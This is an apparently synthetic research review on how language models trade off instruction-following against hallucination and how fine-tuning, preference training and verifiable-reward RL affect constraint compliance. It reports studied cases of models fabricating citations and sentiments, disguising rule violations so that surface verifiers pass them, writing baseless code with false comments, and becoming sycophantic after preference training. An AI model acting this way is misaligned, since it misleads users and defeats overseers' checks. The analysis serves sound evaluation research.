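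These results can't show whether the two failures occur in the same answer, because each item tests for only one of them. The almond prompt, for example, tests for commas but not for invented explanations.

### When the best-known answers break the rule

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Much of the best-known work in computer science appears at conferences, so a model that just lists famous papers will break the journal requirement. The models had no search tool. Each ran with and without reasoning (for Gemini, with as little as possible instead of none), which gave 250 records per condition. Twenty students then looked up every title on Google Scholar.

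The prompt left models no way to abstain, because it required ten records with every field filled in and prohibited any explanation. A model could use the confidence score required with each record to mark a paper as doubtful, but it couldn't leave the paper out.

| Record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
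| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these problems | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(Niimi's table gives 8.8% for the invented papers from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but the counts, 20 out of 250, give 8.0%.)

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the rule and listed real conference papers and preprints. With reasoning, they broke the rule openly far less often but altered or invented more records. The rise in altered records was statistically significant for both models, but the rise in invented ones was significant only for Gemini.

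The table supports a milder claim than Niimi's conclusion that reasoning models replace open violations with distortions that are harder to detect. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's open violations fell by 61.6 percentage points, while its altered and invented records rose by only 8.8 points. Gemini's open violations fell by 40 points, and its altered and invented records rose by 12. Real journal articles, which the user wanted, therefore replaced most of the lost violations.

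The effect of reasoning on overall accuracy also depended on the model. When the models reasoned, the share of records with every detail correct, not counting the journal rule, rose from 56% to 66% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 63% to 49% for Gemini.

The altered records are still a serious problem. One model, for example, moved the paper "Autoformer" from the NeurIPS conference, where it appeared, to a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, and made up a volume and page numbers. Someone who checks only that the paper exists would miss the change, and so would a verifier that checks only whether the record names a journal. The record seems to follow the instruction, but the paper isn't a journal article, so the record both breaks the instruction and contains a fabrication.

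The wholly invented papers were also easy to believe. Of the 57 that the reasoning models produced, 25 were surveys and 19 named an IEEE journal. A title with "a review" in it is plausible for almost any subject.

Reasoning may not improve compliance this much with other constraints. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that thinking helped models meet constraints that need planning or counting across the whole answer, but made them worse at meeting exact requirements that one stray token can break.

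### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Companies often have a model fill in a form instead of writing ordinary text so that other software can read the result. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when the honest answer doesn't fit the form. The model is given a social media post with the number of likes and replies it received, but not the text of the replies. The form requires the model to describe how people reacted, but any claim about what they said or felt is fabricated.

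Usman gave 13 models the same posts and the same question in three formats:

- two to four sentences of ordinary text;
- JSON in which the model can write "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty;
- JSON with required fields, including a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

The table shows how often some of the models fabricated a reaction:

| Model | Ordinary text | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
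|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 made up information in one of 40 answers when it could write ordinary text, and in all 40 when it had to fill in required fields. In one answer, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

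Usman says the form itself causes hallucination, which fits GPT-5.5 well but not most of the other models. The nine open models already fabricated in an average of 91% of their ordinary answers, so required fields could add little. Claude Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in ordinary text.

Giving the model a way to avoid making up an answer doesn't always help either. GPT-5.5 always used it and Claude Opus used it 91% of the time, but eight of the nine open models used it at most 8% of the time. Usman also ran five open models with software that forces the output to fit the form but still allows "insufficient evidence" or an empty field. In about 200 trials, the models never used this option for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, often after filling in everything else. Since the models could have answered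 honestly, the form alone can't explain why they usually didn't.

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus avoided fabricating answers mostly by refusing to fill in the required form. In all 40 trials, Haiku explained in prose why it couldn't answer, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These responses are honest, but they break the format instruction, and software that expects JSON can't use them.

Usman then added an instruction not to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the task with ordinary text, this had reduced fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. When those models invented a sentiment, they were both hallucinating and disobeying an explicit instruction. The instruction eliminated fabrication in one open model, Phi-4, which left the fields empty. Each model had only ten trials. The prompt also asked for two incompatible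 things, so the result mainly shows which instruction each model followed when they conflicted.

A second set of prompts used 20 customer support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment every time, but it never invented a quote and instead wrote that none was available. It could write this disclaimer in a text field, but not when choosing from a fixed list of sentiments. Still, some of those sentiments are closer to guesses than to inventions. For example, "frustrated" is a fairly reasonable guess about a customer with a high-priority ticket who has already called three times.

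The Claude models never fabricated on these tickets. Even Claude Sonnet, which invented reactions to 90% of the posts, refused to describe the customer without a transcript. Opus returned JSON in its own format that reported insufficient data. When the transcript was available, all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't just general caution.

### When the model can say that the answer isn't there

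Models fabricate much less when a question is easy to decline. In a second experiment, Eliav gave five models descriptions of a fictional universe with 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. The descriptions were 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long. Some questions asked for a detail that the text never gave, and no model invented an answer in the 5,760 responses to these questions.

The same five models almost never followed every rule in a list of 80, though they apparently fabricated very little. This shows that a model can be very poor at one kind of instruction-following and still be good at not fabricating. Because the two were tested with different prompts, the results don't rule out that the failures sometimes occur together.

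The zero is less impressive than it looks because the test counted any refusal to answer as correct, and models refused more often as the text approached the maximum length they could handle. On questions containing a false figure that the model should have corrected, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% with 2,000 tokens of text to 89.6% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 15.4% with 2,000 tokens to 78.8% with 512,000. Some of the apparently honest answers about missing details may have been refusals of the same kind.

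Eliav found no fabrication about details missing from the text, but the models did give some wrong answers about details that were in it. In one condition with 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 gave no answer to about a quarter of the questions about these details and a wrong answer to about one in twelve.

### Impossible coding requests

A request can also be impossible because it relies on something that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 coding requests that no program can satisfy and tested 17 open models on them. Some requests require a software package that nobody has published, and others require an algorithm that mathematicians have proved impossible. According to an LLM judge, the models wrote code with no real basis 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the other answers avoided the problem legitimately, for example by correcting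 a misspelled package name.

When Dasu and colleagues made small changes that turned 91 of the unsolvable requests into solvable ones, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 tries. Low refusal rates may help models stay helpful on ordinary requests, but the models could probably refuse much more often before wrongful refusals became a problem for users.

The judge also recorded how the models behaved when they wrote baseless code:

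- In 66% of these answers, the model gave the code confidently, with no warning.
- In 19%, it warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway.
- In 13%, it quietly solved a different task or dropped a constraint.

Only the last group clearly involves ignoring the instruction. Suppose a user asks for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory. This is impossible, because the program has to remember which items it has seen. A model might break the constraint by writing an ordinary counter whose memory use grows, and add a false comment saying that its memory use is fixed.

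Instruction failures and hallucinations seem to occur together often. In 88% of the answers that substituted another task, the code could run but a comment, a name or the explanation made a false claim about it. This is some of the best evidence that the two failures occur in the same answer, but it covers only impossible requests. The labels for the models' behavior are also rough, since the judge agreed with a human on them only 67% of the time, compared with 94% on whether an answer was a hallucination.

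Confident fabrications can come from following an instruction. For example, when a user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package, the model may provide it, complete with an installation command and invented options. The model has followed the instruction as closely as it can, but a developer might have been better off if it had ignored the package name and used a real package.

### Possible shared causes

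One possible cause is a strong prior, where an answer the model learned in training outweighs what is in the prompt. Wu and colleagues looked at where a small model directed its attention when a prompt contradicted its stored knowledge. The model spread its attention over general words instead of concentrating on the evidence, and it answered from memory. Attention maps don't prove why a model gave an answer, but this pattern fits the explanation and resembles the habits that *Inverse IFEval* tests.

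A strong prior can cause either failure without the other. When the learned answer is true, as with the famous conference papers, the model breaks the instruction but says nothing false. When the learned answer is outdated or wrong, the model makes a factual error, but it may break no instruction if the user only asked a question. The two failures occur together when the user tells the model to rely on a document and the model gives a false answer from memory instead.

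Weak use of the prompt could also cause both instruction failures and hallucination. A model that loses track of part of a long input might miss a rule in one place and a fact in another. Long documents worsen recall in Eliav's tests, and long conversations make models less likely to follow constraints, but these results come from different experiments. A better test would put a rule and a fact in the same part of a long prompt and check whether models tend to miss them together.

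Some fabrications happen instead because the model relies too much on the prompt. Qwen3-4B accepted the false passage about Einstein, and the coding models accepted the names of packages that don't exist. Visible mistakes misled the coding models much less often. A misspelled package name led to baseless code 14% of the time, compared with 94% for correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript packages. If some fabrications come from ignoring the prompt and others from relying on it too much, training a model to follow prompts more closely could reduce one kind and increase the other. This may partly explain why PRISM found such a weak link between instruction errors and knowledge errors.

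Current training may also favor guessing over saying "I don't know", an argument by Kalai et al. that both Niimi and Dasu et al. cite. Usman adds that developers train models strictly to follow a format but only gently to abstain, so models tend to follow the format when the two conflict. Usman's evidence is indirect. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus mostly refused to fill in the required form for the posts, while Claude Sonnet, which is between them in size, filled it in. Differences in training would explain this better than size does, but Usman didn't train any models to check.

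The coding answers that begin with a warning are stronger evidence that something besides ignorance is involved, because they include the code even after acknowledging that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible. The rate of baseless code also varied with the phrasing of the request, from 64% when the request was for internal documentation to 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request appeared with only one phrasing, so differences between the requests may account for some of that gap.

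The same pressure to be helpful could make a model break a constraint without inventing anything. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) describes GPT-5 explaining impressionism accurately but in 149 words, despite a 35-word limit. When the researchers removed what they call the helpfulness signal, it wrote 24 words and remained accurate. They blame training for helpfulness for the long answer, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5, so the comparison probably shows the effect of a different prompt.

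### When the failures coincide and when one replaces the other

The connection between instruction failures and hallucination depends largely on whether the set T of true answers the model can give overlaps with the set C of answers that meet every constraint.

If T and C overlap, the model can satisfy both, and one failure doesn't have to lead to the other. For the question about impressionism, thousands of true answers fit in 35 words, and GPT-5's long answer broke the limit without saying anything false. The same applies to most constraints on length, format and language. Even an off-target translation can be faithful to the original.

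If T and C don't overlap, every answer has to fail in some way:

T ∩ C = ∅

The model can break a constraint, as Claude Haiku did when it refused to fill in the form, or say something false, as GPT-5.5 did. Because one failure replaces the other here, training the model to follow the format more strictly may increase fabrication while lowering the measured rate of instruction failures.

When an instruction requires every claim to be true, a hallucination is also a failure to follow the instruction. "Cite only real journal articles" and "use only the attached document" work in much the same way. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) gave Mistral 7B instructions that specified how factual its answers had to be. When every fact had to be correct, none of the model's answers met the requirement. After training on this kind of request, 23.6% did, because the model had learned to leave out facts it was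 unsure of.

A verifier can make these cases look like replacement. The altered record of the Autoformer paper is outside both T and C, but a program that checks only whether the journal field contains a journal's name would place it in C. The measured rate of instruction failures would fall, though the user still had not received a journal article. To detect the error, the verifier would have to look up the paper.

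Developers can often avoid the conflict by changing the constraints. If the form accepts "unknown", or the prompt allows fewer than ten articles, an honest answer can meet every constraint. Niimi recommends giving models such an option, and it eliminated GPT-5.5's fabrications in Usman's test. For models that seldom use the option, the software would also have to check that the evidence exists before prompting the model to describe it.

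## Training on examples and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can both greatly reduce instruction-following failures, but how much they help depends on whether the training data contains constraints.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Each example in supervised fine-tuning is a request followed by a good answer, with fixed markers to show where the answer begins. For instance, the request might be to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the answer would be "¿Cuál es la capital de Francia?" The model reads the whole text, but the training scores its predictions only on the answer. *SciIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following in science, gives the usual loss:

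loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the request and yₜ is token t of the example answer. If the model gives the first Spanish token a probability of 5%, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at 90%. The training algorithm adjusts the model slightly to lower the total loss, then moves on to more examples.

In pretraining data, a request can plausibly be followed by many things, including more requests. In fine-tuning examples, the text after the marker that separates the request from the response always does what the request says, so the model has to use the request to predict it. With thousands of varied requests, learning to treat the text before the marker as an instruction works better than memorizing each case.

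This loss has no term for whether an answer meets a constraint. If the example answer has exactly 100 words, as the prompt requested, the model learns to predict each token and then to stop. If it instead gives a high probability to adding another sentence, the loss rises only at about the last token, even though the extra sentence would break the constraint.

Short answers also carry little weight in training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) count every token equally in *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe, which generally worked better for them than counting every example equally. A 300-token answer then has 100 times the weight of a 3-token one, so a few examples of "respond with only the letter" may have little effect.

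### From human answers to synthetic ones

Google's FLAN, from 2021, trained a model on existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. In 2022, InstructGPT used contractors' answers to prompts closer to what users ask for. Later that year, Self-Instruct had GPT-3 write new requests and answers, starting from a small set written by people.

Current recipes combine these sources on a much larger scale and add further training stages. Lambert and colleagues used about 939,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, including about 90,000 from a later version of FLAN. GPT-4o generated many of the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a newer family of open models, lists about 2.27 million examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Other language models generated most of those answers.

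### Making examples with constraints

One way to make training data for constraints is to add them to existing requests. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, started with requests that people had sent to chatbots and used GPT-4o to:

1. add one or two constraints on content, format, language or length;
2. discard the prompt if the constraints conflict, such as all lowercase text with a word in capitals;
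3. repeat with another of the four categories, up to all four;
4. reword the prompt, so that the constraints appear in a list, in ordinary sentences or through worked examples.

Six people spent four weeks checking the resulting 9,106 prompts and their verifiers. Ye and colleagues trained on 7,906 and kept 1,200 for testing. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each constraint met, so the gains below come from using the data with that method, not with supervised fine-tuning. The IFEval scores are strict prompt-level accuracy.

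| Model | Their own test, before | After | IFEval, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32.7% | 82.1% | 61.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 56.2% | 86.9% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, no thinking | 60.0% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 87.1% |

Llama improved most on prompts with all four categories of constraint, from 12% to 84%. The gains on IFEval were much smaller, probably because the other test came from the same process as the training data. Qwen3 14B gained only one point on IFEval, where it already did well.

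A language model can also write the whole request. Lambert and colleagues gave GPT-4o an example constraint and asked for a new request with a constraint of that kind. To vary the requests, they also included a description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher. This produced 29,980 examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model without these examples and similar ones for math and code, its IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%.

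*Olmo 3* compares this kind of data with others. Its developers started with 100,000 examples of reasoning and added up to 100,000 of one other kind:

| Examples added | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Requests in many languages | 39.6% |
| Safety | 40.9% |
| Ordinary chats | 48.8% |
| Verified math solutions | 53.4% |
| Requests with constraints | 70.4% |

Even training on math helped, but training on constraints helped about twice as much. These gains come partly from training for the test, because the Tülu examples cover IFEval's 25 constraint types and the Olmo examples follow the same method. This may partly explain why Tülu 3 8B did much worse on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints.

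Another method takes an existing answer and extends the request with constraints the answer already meets. For example, if an explanation of photosynthesis has two paragraphs and 83 words, a model can add "use two paragraphs and stay under 100 words" to the request, which makes the explanation a correct example. According to *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024), this costs less than generating new answers and introduces fewer errors. But the constraints can only describe features that existing answers have, so the method would almost never produce an example of unusual writing, such as an essay without the letter "e".

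Developers can generate new answers and filter them with verifiers. For *Olmo 3*, the developers had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answer prompts that contained constraints, and kept only the answers that passed. Soft constraints need a different filter. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), an automated system for fine-tuning models, uses a dataset that keeps the best of six answers to each prompt, as judged against a rubric.

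Training on fewer but better examples doesn't necessarily improve instruction-following. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested several ways of selecting high-quality examples. The selected examples raised scores on knowledge and answer quality, but training on all the data consistently gave better results on IFEval. The paper attributes this to instruction-following depending more on covering many kinds of request. This fits the results on language confusion, where a small share of non-English examples made a large difference.

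### Learning from pairs

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model what to write but not what to avoid. Preference training adds a worse answer for comparison. InstructGPT needed a separate reward model for this, but a later method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(y_c|x) / p_ref(y_c|x)) − log(p(y_r|x) / p_ref(y_r|x))])

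Here x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns an answer probability p, and a frozen copy made before training began assigns it p_ref. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

Take the prompt "Explain photosynthesis in 60 words or less." The chosen answer has 42 words, and the rejected one has 90 words and more detail. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of the short answer by 2 and lowers that of the long one by 3. With β = 0.1, the loss becomes:

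−log σ(0.1 × [2 − (−3)]) = −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.47 if the short answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the long one's by 6. The model can therefore learn to avoid the long answer without becoming more likely to write the short one.

A single pair also doesn't show why one answer was preferred. The short answer might be friendlier as well as shorter. To learn that the limit matters, the model needs many pairs in which keeping to the limit is the only consistent difference.

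Lambert and colleagues made most of their preference pairs by collecting four answers to each prompt from different models. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen answer, and one of the others became the rejected answer. An answer could therefore be chosen even if it broke a constraint, and this seems to have happened often. When they ran verifiers on the chosen answers in a set of more than 66,000 pairs with added constraints, only about 26,000 pairs passed. Adding those pairs to the training data raised the IFEval score by just one point.

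Another kind of pair worked better. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected answer to the original. For example, if the original asks for three paragraphs and the relaxed version doesn't, the rejected answer might have five. Training on nearly 20,000 of these pairs raised IFEval scores significantly, with little loss of other abilities.

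The value of such pairs may help explain why preference training improved some models much more than others:

| Model | IFEval, examples only | IFEval, after preference training | IFBench, examples only | IFBench, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8% | 81.1% | not given | not given |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1% | 82.6% | not given | not given |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 81.7% | 82.0% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
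| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 87.7% | 87.3% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 77.9% | 75.9% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 83.7% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 34.4% |

Tülu 3 8B trained on the pairs made by relaxing a constraint, and the 70B model didn't. The larger model also started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve.

The Think models, which reason before answering, got slightly worse at following instructions. In their preference pairs, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The weaker model's answers are worse in many ways, and the stronger model's may break constraints too, so a model can learn little about following constraints from these pairs. Training on them did improve the Think models' reasoning and coding, even though supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone had made the Olmo model worse.

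### Training for length limits

People and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so ordinary preference training can teach a model to write too much. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) measured the effect on 802 prompts that began "Answer the following instruction using [N] words or less". Each limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to the same prompt without a limit, which made it harder to meet than upper limits usually are. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%.

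To train models to keep to limits, the researchers took 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked and dropped the 223 whose lengths differed by less than ten words. They turned each remaining pair into two new ones:

- With a loose limit, ten words above the longer answer, both answers fit and the original preference stands.
- With a tight limit, somewhere between the two lengths, only the shorter answer fits, so it wins even if people had preferred the longer one.

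If people otherwise prefer the earlier 90-word explanation of photosynthesis to the other one, it should rank higher under a 100-word limit but lower under a 60-word limit. The model then has to use the number to determine which answer is better. If the training examples had only tight limits, the model could learn to be brief whenever a prompt mentioned length.

This gave 5,954 new pairs, which the researchers combined with the original ones for DPO. (The paper says that the preference flipped in 1,083 of the new pairs, but by its own rule it should have flipped in 1,894.)

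| Starting model | Over the limit, ordinary DPO | Over the limit, with length pairs | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, with length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, pretrained | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a strong answer that was within the limit. A model answer over the limit lost automatically, so some of the gain in win rate comes directly from keeping to the limit.

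Training a model to be brief in general worked less well. After training with a version of DPO that penalizes long answers, the pretrained Llama 2 still exceeded the limit 45.0% of the time at the best setting. When the researchers cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original length, the model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded them almost every time, while the model trained on length pairs did so less than 10% of the time. Few of its training examples had limits that short, so it had learned more than a typical answer length.

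However, the training and test prompts used the same sentence to state the limit, and other studies found that wording has a large effect on how well models follow length constraints. The training covered only upper limits. On prompts with no limit, the pretrained Llama 2's win rate rose from 8.6% to 9.9%, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell from 25.8% to 22.7%, although it hardly changed after a correction for length.

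### Does instruction training make models less truthful?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found evidence of a conflict between instruction training and faithfulness to a source.

In one study, researchers first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from supplied passages and to summarize news articles. They then trained it on general instruction data and compared its scores before and after. GPT-4 rated LLaMA-7B's answers to open-ended requests, and another model measured faithfulness by checking whether sentences in the source supported those in the answer.

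The instruction score rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks where the model wrote answers or summaries in its own words, but only slightly on tasks where it copied a phrase from the passage. The model also wrote longer answers after the second round of training, which gave it more chances to add unsupported claims, but faithfulness fell substantially even among short answers.

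The prompts for these tasks included an instruction not to add information beyond the supplied text. By GPT-4's ratings, the model had become better at following instructions, yet it apparently broke this one more often. Those ratings measure the quality of answers to open-ended requests, not whether the model keeps to an explicit constraint.

Training in the reverse order had the opposite effect. Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, became more faithful after training on the supplied passages and articles, but its instruction score fell from 0.79 to 0.49. Shorter answers explained part of that drop. In a sample of requests, the score fell by 36.8%, compared with 22.0% among answers of similar length.

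These results don't show that obedience and truthfulness conflict in general. Any second round of training can erode what a model learned in the first, as math training did to Llama 3.1 8B in the PRISM tests. When Wu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data instead, Vicuna kept most of both abilities:

| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness in its own words | Faithfulness when copying a phrase | Instruction score |
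|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Supplied texts only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of data, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(The paper gives 0.85 for RESET in the model's own words, but the three scores behind it average 0.88.)

An answer scored only if it appeared word for word in the passages, so a correct answer written as a full sentence could fail. Vicuna's 0.10 in the first row therefore doesn't mean that it made up nine answers out of ten.

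RESET, the remedy proposed by Wu and colleagues, continues from the model trained on mixed data. For each of 8,000 training prompts, the model writes several answers at different settings, such as a higher or lower temperature. Automatic judges then score each answer:

score = task score + 2 × (instruction score or faithfulness score)

The instruction score applies to open-ended requests, and the faithfulness score applies to tasks with a supplied text. The model then trains briefly on the best answer to each prompt. RESET-S samples twice as many answers but keeps only 2,000 examples, and it did at least as well on most measures.

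On WikiSum, a summarization test that was not in the training data, both versions raised faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.95. But the same kind of judge chose the training answers and measured the gain. Some of the gain may also come from copying more of the source, which would raise the score on an automatic test of whether the source supports the summary.

### Why another comparison found the opposite

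Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, found that instruction-tuned models were usually more faithful than the pretrained models they came from. They averaged several tests into a faithfulness score, for sticking to the prompt, and a factuality score, for agreement with facts about the world. The changes after tuning, in points out of 100, were:

| Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
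|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |

Five of the seven models became more faithful after instruction tuning, and four became more factual. Hong and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and factuality, but the model that gained most in faithfulness also became more factual, and Vicuna became much more factual with only a slight loss of faithfulness. The results better support the weaker claim that instruction tuning doesn't reliably make a model more factual.

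The two studies used "faithfulness" to mean different things. The leaderboard's faithfulness score includes IFEval, so a model can raise its score by using the right number of paragraphs. The leaderboard also grades summaries by how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary, which is a poor way to detect an invented sentence. In the experiment on LLaMA-7B, an overlap score barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.32, while the score for support in the source fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

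The starting models also differed. Wu and colleagues began with a model they had just trained to stick to a source, so later training could weaken that skill. The leaderboard compares tuned models with pretrained ones that never had such training.

### Evidence from newer models

A repeat of the LLaMA-7B experiment on a current leading model is hard to find. The open recipes provide some indirect evidence because they include scores after each stage of training.

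In the most direct comparison, Lambert and colleagues left out their synthetic examples for constraints, math and code. Including them raised Tülu 3 8B's IFEval score by 19.2 points. It lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 48.9% to 46.8%, and barely changed the score on PopQA, a test of knowledge about lesser-known people and things. The examples for math and code may have caused some of the small drop in truthfulness.

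TruthfulQA scores also fell as the total amount of fine-tuning data grew, but preference training then raised Tülu 3 8B's score from 46.8% to 56.1%. It may have helped that GPT-4o rated the answers used in preference training for honesty and truthfulness as well as instruction-following.

PopQA scores show no consistent pattern across the stages:

| Model | After examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
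|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 16.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 23.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% |

IFEval scores rose in the last stage for all five models, while PopQA scores fell for four of them. PopQA doesn't distinguish an invented answer from an admission of ignorance, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more fabrication.

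Preference training can also make a model too agreeable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after preference training. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the effect. The rate was lower when the model trained only on preference pairs judged by a GPT model than when it trained only on pairs from a strong and a weak model. The choice of pairs therefore affects both how readily a model agrees with its user and how well it follows constraints.

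## Reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes new answers during training and verifiers score them. Lambert and colleagues introduced the method as the last stage of Tülu 3. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, by contrast, the model usually learns from answers collected beforehand.

### One training step

For example, a model might write four different answers to the prompt "Explain photosynthesis in exactly three paragraphs and under 150 words, and use the word 'chlorophyll'." Verifiers check each answer, and its reward is the share of constraints it met.

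| Answer | Constraints met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three | 1.00 | +1.15 |
| B | all but the word limit | 0.67 | +0.23 |
| C | all but the paragraph count | 0.67 | +0.23 |
| D | none | 0.00 | −1.61 |

The advantage comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt:

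advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.36. The training algorithm makes every token of answers A, B and C more likely and every token of D less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. Most versions also include a KL penalty, which limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of itself.

B and C become more likely even though each broke a constraint, because their rewards are above the average. Once the model usually meets all three constraints, the average will be higher, and an answer like B will have a negative advantage.

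Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is 2.65. If four of the eight earn a 1, each of those four gets an advantage of 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias, but notes that removing the division gives less weight to hard prompts with few correct answers, and those prompts may be valuable for learning.

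This training can only reinforce answers that the model already writes some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one passing answer was over 20% higher than with a single attempt, so there were many passing answers to reinforce.

### What the training gained

Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train Tülu 3 8B after its preference training. They added constraints to requests from Tülu's training data and kept a list of conflicting constraints so that no prompt would combine them. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

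| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9% for Tülu on IFBench, but its tables give that score to a Qwen model.)

None of IFBench's constraint types were in the training data. The two sets are still related, because the 29 new types used in training were meant to teach the underlying skills, such as counting and copying.

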